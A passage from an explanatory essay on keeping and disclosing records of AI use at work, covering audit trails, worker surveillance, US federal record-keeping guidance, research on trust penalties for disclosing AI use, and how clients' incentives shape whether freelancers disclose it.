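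Something similar could happen with AI-use records. If a studio's form has a box for "human review completed", people will learn to tick it. A retoucher ten minutes from a deadline may tick it after a glance, and the agency will receive the same record as after a careful check.

One respondent described a more deliberate evasion. Employees had been "performing mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (KPIs are performance targets), and had changed it back after the audit. An auditor who looked only at the current data would have found nothing wrong. An audit trail that logged every edit would have preserved both sets of changes, and hundreds of edits just before an audit followed by hundreds of reversals afterwards are easy to search for. This case is a better argument for chained logs than the mortgage chatbot, because the employees wanted to mislead the auditor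 and left no trace in the final data.

Nearly nine in ten organisations recorded information automatically, but only 11% had faced outside questions about their records. The second figure may be the most important for accountability. In Bovens's terms, most organisations had never had to debate their records with an outside forum, though their own managers may have questioned them.

The survey has clear limits. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and most had five years' experience or less. Participants reported what they had noticed, so the 23% won't include employees who evade records successfully. A manager may well call a change positive when the staff dislike it. The questions also covered algorithmic systems in general, including hiring and logistics software, so the percentages can't be applied directly to illustrators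 or consultants.

### Logs as surveillance

In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations used records "to monitor or improve staff performance", and 31% said their organisations kept records to comply with laws and regulations. Some respondents described employees who became depressed or less focused, and one blamed an "Orwellian feeling". Monitoring can also extend to workers elsewhere in a supply chain, since 29% said their organisations recorded information about other organisations' employees.

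The studio's log might include when the retoucher started and finished each edit. The agency needs to know that the left third of the picture is AI-generated, but it could also use the times to work out that the job took 40 minutes and offer less for the next one. A retoucher who expects this has a good reason to work on a private account, and the log would then lack the entries most likely to matter.

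Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit trails to justify surveillance of workers. They recommend keeping basic facts about an interaction instead of its full text, removing personal details, and logging who reads the log. A contract could also restrict why the log is read, for instance by letting the agency open the studio's log to investigate a complaint but not to negotiate fees. This would be hard to enforce, because the agency can't forget what it has read. It would be safer for the studio to keep the detailed log and give the agency only the entries about the finished file.

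### What US agencies have to keep

Any organisation that logs AI use has to decide what it can throw away. In August 2026 the US National Archives and Records Administration, which oversees federal record-keeping, issued guidance on this. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that using AI does not in itself create a federal record.

| Material | Must the agency keep it? |
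|---|---|
| AI results the agency relies on in a decision | Yes |
| Prompts that officials circulate or use for official purposes | Yes |
| AI models or code written by or for the agency | Yes |
| Query results that nobody used | No |
| Private meeting notes made for "personal convenience" | No |
| Commercial products such as ChatGPT, without significant changes | No |

Each agency has to decide whether an item counts as a record. If an official relied on an AI summary to score a company's bid, the agency should keep the summary. Keeping it would help a losing bidder who suspects that the summary left something out.

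Letting agencies discard unused query results is a sensible compromise, since keeping every query from millions of users would bury the useful ones and expose a lot of private thinking. But unused results sometimes matter. Suppose an official asks a chatbot ten times whether a bidder is qualified, gets nine favourable answers and relies on the tenth, which is unfavourable. The agency must keep the tenth answer, but the official might reasonably treat the other nine as unused and discard them. A reviewer would then see one unfavourable answer and no sign that the official had kept asking until they got it. Agencies could fix this by keeping every attempt at a question once they rely on any of the answers.

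### Does admitting AI use cost trust?

Someone who keeps an accurate record still has to decide whether to show it to a client. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The researchers think this is partly because people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so AI use makes the work seem less legitimate. A positive view of technology reduced the effect only slightly.

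They also found that trust could fall the most when someone used AI without saying so and others exposed it. A freelancer therefore loses some trust by disclosing AI use and risks losing more by hiding it.

Later research supports part of this. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) reports similar penalties in studies of news, but effects in both directions from disclosure in advertising. All of those studies used American, Dutch or British samples. In an experiment in *LLM or Human?* (2026), labelling a writer as an AI user did not change how much people trusted the quality of the text, but made the writer seem less qualified. Seeming less qualified may hurt a freelancer who depends on repeat work more than lower trust in the text would.

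The amount of detail in a disclosure matters too. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust and subscriptions fell only with the detailed version, but readers checked the sources more often with either disclosure. The sample is small, and readers aren't clients, but a short notice that prompts people to check the work without putting them off is close to ideal. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust from an AI label. Consultants and journalists could offer the same kind of list.

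*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a contrary result from an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues on research abstracts. Without a disclosure, readers speculated about whether AI had written the text. A disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. Readers found abstracts written by a person and edited by AI the clearest, while abstracts written entirely by AI scored worst on quality and trust. These results may differ from Schilke and Reimann's because the readers already suspected AI, so a disclosure of light editing reassured them. If so, the penalty may shrink as clients come to assume that everyone uses AI.

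Software may also judge disclosures. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that assess research papers and found no penalty for disclosing AI assistance, but all the systems gave lower scores to papers whose authors said AI had done all the work. An agency that screens bids with AI could check its own system for this bias by changing only the disclosure in a bid and comparing the scores.

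### When concealment pays

Suppose a client pays $2,000 less for a job if the supplier discloses AI use. If the supplier hides it and the client finds out, the supplier loses $25,000 in refunds and future work. A supplier who cares only about money gains from concealment as long as the chance of discovery is below

2,000 / 25,000 = 8%

If the chance of being caught is 3%, for example, hiding the AI use costs an average of $750 and saves $2,000. At 12%, hiding it costs an average of $3,000, so disclosing it is cheaper.

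The client can reduce what suppliers lose by disclosing AI use, or check more often. Checks can miss hidden AI use, so the table shows how many jobs a client would have to check to reach the break-even point if each check detects it half the time or one time in ten. The table assumes the client has no other way of finding out.

| Situation | Break-even chance of discovery | Jobs to check if half of checks succeed | Jobs to check if one in ten succeeds |
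|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 discount, $25,000 loss | 8% | 16% | 80% |
| $500 discount, $25,000 loss | 2% | 4% | 20% |
| $2,000 discount, supplier has only $10,000 to lose | 20% | 40% | Impossible |
| No discount, $25,000 loss | 0% | None | None |

If checks are unreliable, by far the most effective thing a client can do is reduce the discount it expects for work done with AI. Paying less for work that took less time is often fair, but the client could agree on a price for the finished work before asking about AI, so that the supplier doesn't lose money by answering truthfully.

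If the loss of trust after disclosure also costs the supplier $1,000 in future work, the break-even chance rises to 12%. If exposure damages trust more than disclosure does, as Schilke and Reimann found, the loss from exposure will exceed $25,000 and the break-even chance will fall.

Clients probably can't count on a high chance of discovering undisclosed AI use. For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers and surveyed other freelancers and 145 clients. Nearly two-thirds of the workers surveyed believed clients could usually recognise AI use, but clients rated their own ability only slightly above the middle of a five-point scale. The freelance platforms offered no detection tools. Schilke and Reimann suggest that strict enforcement with AI detectors could encourage disclosure, but Burr & Forman's *Gen-AI Misuse in Procurement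 Litigation* warns that detection software is unreliable, so a client that relied on it might punish suppliers who had told the truth.

The law firm also counted 20 decisions on AI misuse in US procurement disputes in 2025. Only three litigants admitted using a language model, and eight denied it implausibly. The tribunals issued 15 warnings, a much milder consequence than $25,000, and only two sanctions. Litigants may have behaved differently from freelancers, and the count includes only cases that tribunals noticed, usually because of invented citations.

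The calculation also overstates how scheming most freelancers are. Of the 41 whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed, 16 disclosed AI use only if a client asked, and three would not disclose it at all. Most who kept quiet did so because they thought mentioning AI was unnecessary or awkward, like telling a boss which program they used for email, rather than because they feared the client's reaction. About a quarter of clients expected workers to volunteer the information, but fewer than one in ten workers said they would. A client can find out whether these workers used AI by asking them, without a penalty or a detector.

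Clients also need to ask about AI use in a way that encourages workers to disclose it. Workers were more willing to disclose AI use under policies that allowed it. Under a ban, they often saw disclosure as a confession and stayed silent, although clients who banned AI expected to hear about any violation. King Features' ban gave its freelancer the same incentive to stay silent. Hwang and colleagues recommend a "disclosure ladder", under which proofreading might need no disclosure, substantial drafting would need a summary of the process, and fully automated work might need approval in advance. Clients would have to give examples for each step, because they and workers disagreed about what counts as minor use. The study found that clients always considered generating ideas a major use of AI, while many workers thought early brainstorming was minor.

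### The four questions

Employees usually make entries in an internal log because their employer requires it, and the employer has no duty to anyone else to keep those records unless a law or contract imposes one. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 16% of respondents said outsiders were mainly responsible for defining what their organisation recorded.

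A client with access to a chained log can check in seconds whether the entries still fit together. To find out whether anything is missing, it has to compare the log with evidence the supplier doesn't control, such as a toolmaker's billing records or the client's own copies of earlier drafts. Suppliers may refuse to share a full log because it contains other clients' secrets. Ojewale and colleagues propose that suppliers share signed references to particular entries, with a few harmless details, so an auditor can confirm the entries exist without reading the whole log.

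Venergy's altered statements cost it a $4.23 million claim, and a lawyer told Nextgov/FCW that criminal penalties were possible if prosecutors could prove who had falsified the documents and why. In ordinary work, a false entry may have no consequences because nobody outside asks to see it. An employee who neglects the log might get a reprimand, while the employer may benefit from the gap if the missing entry would have shown that a manager skipped a check.

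If the photographer sued and a court ordered the studio to produce its log, the waiver in entry 3 would be much more useful than a general statement that the picture involved AI, because it would name the person who decided not to look for similar pictures. A cautious studio might therefore prefer not to record waivers. The agency could prevent this by accepting only pictures that come with a completed search or a signed waiver, and by keeping its own copy of the record.
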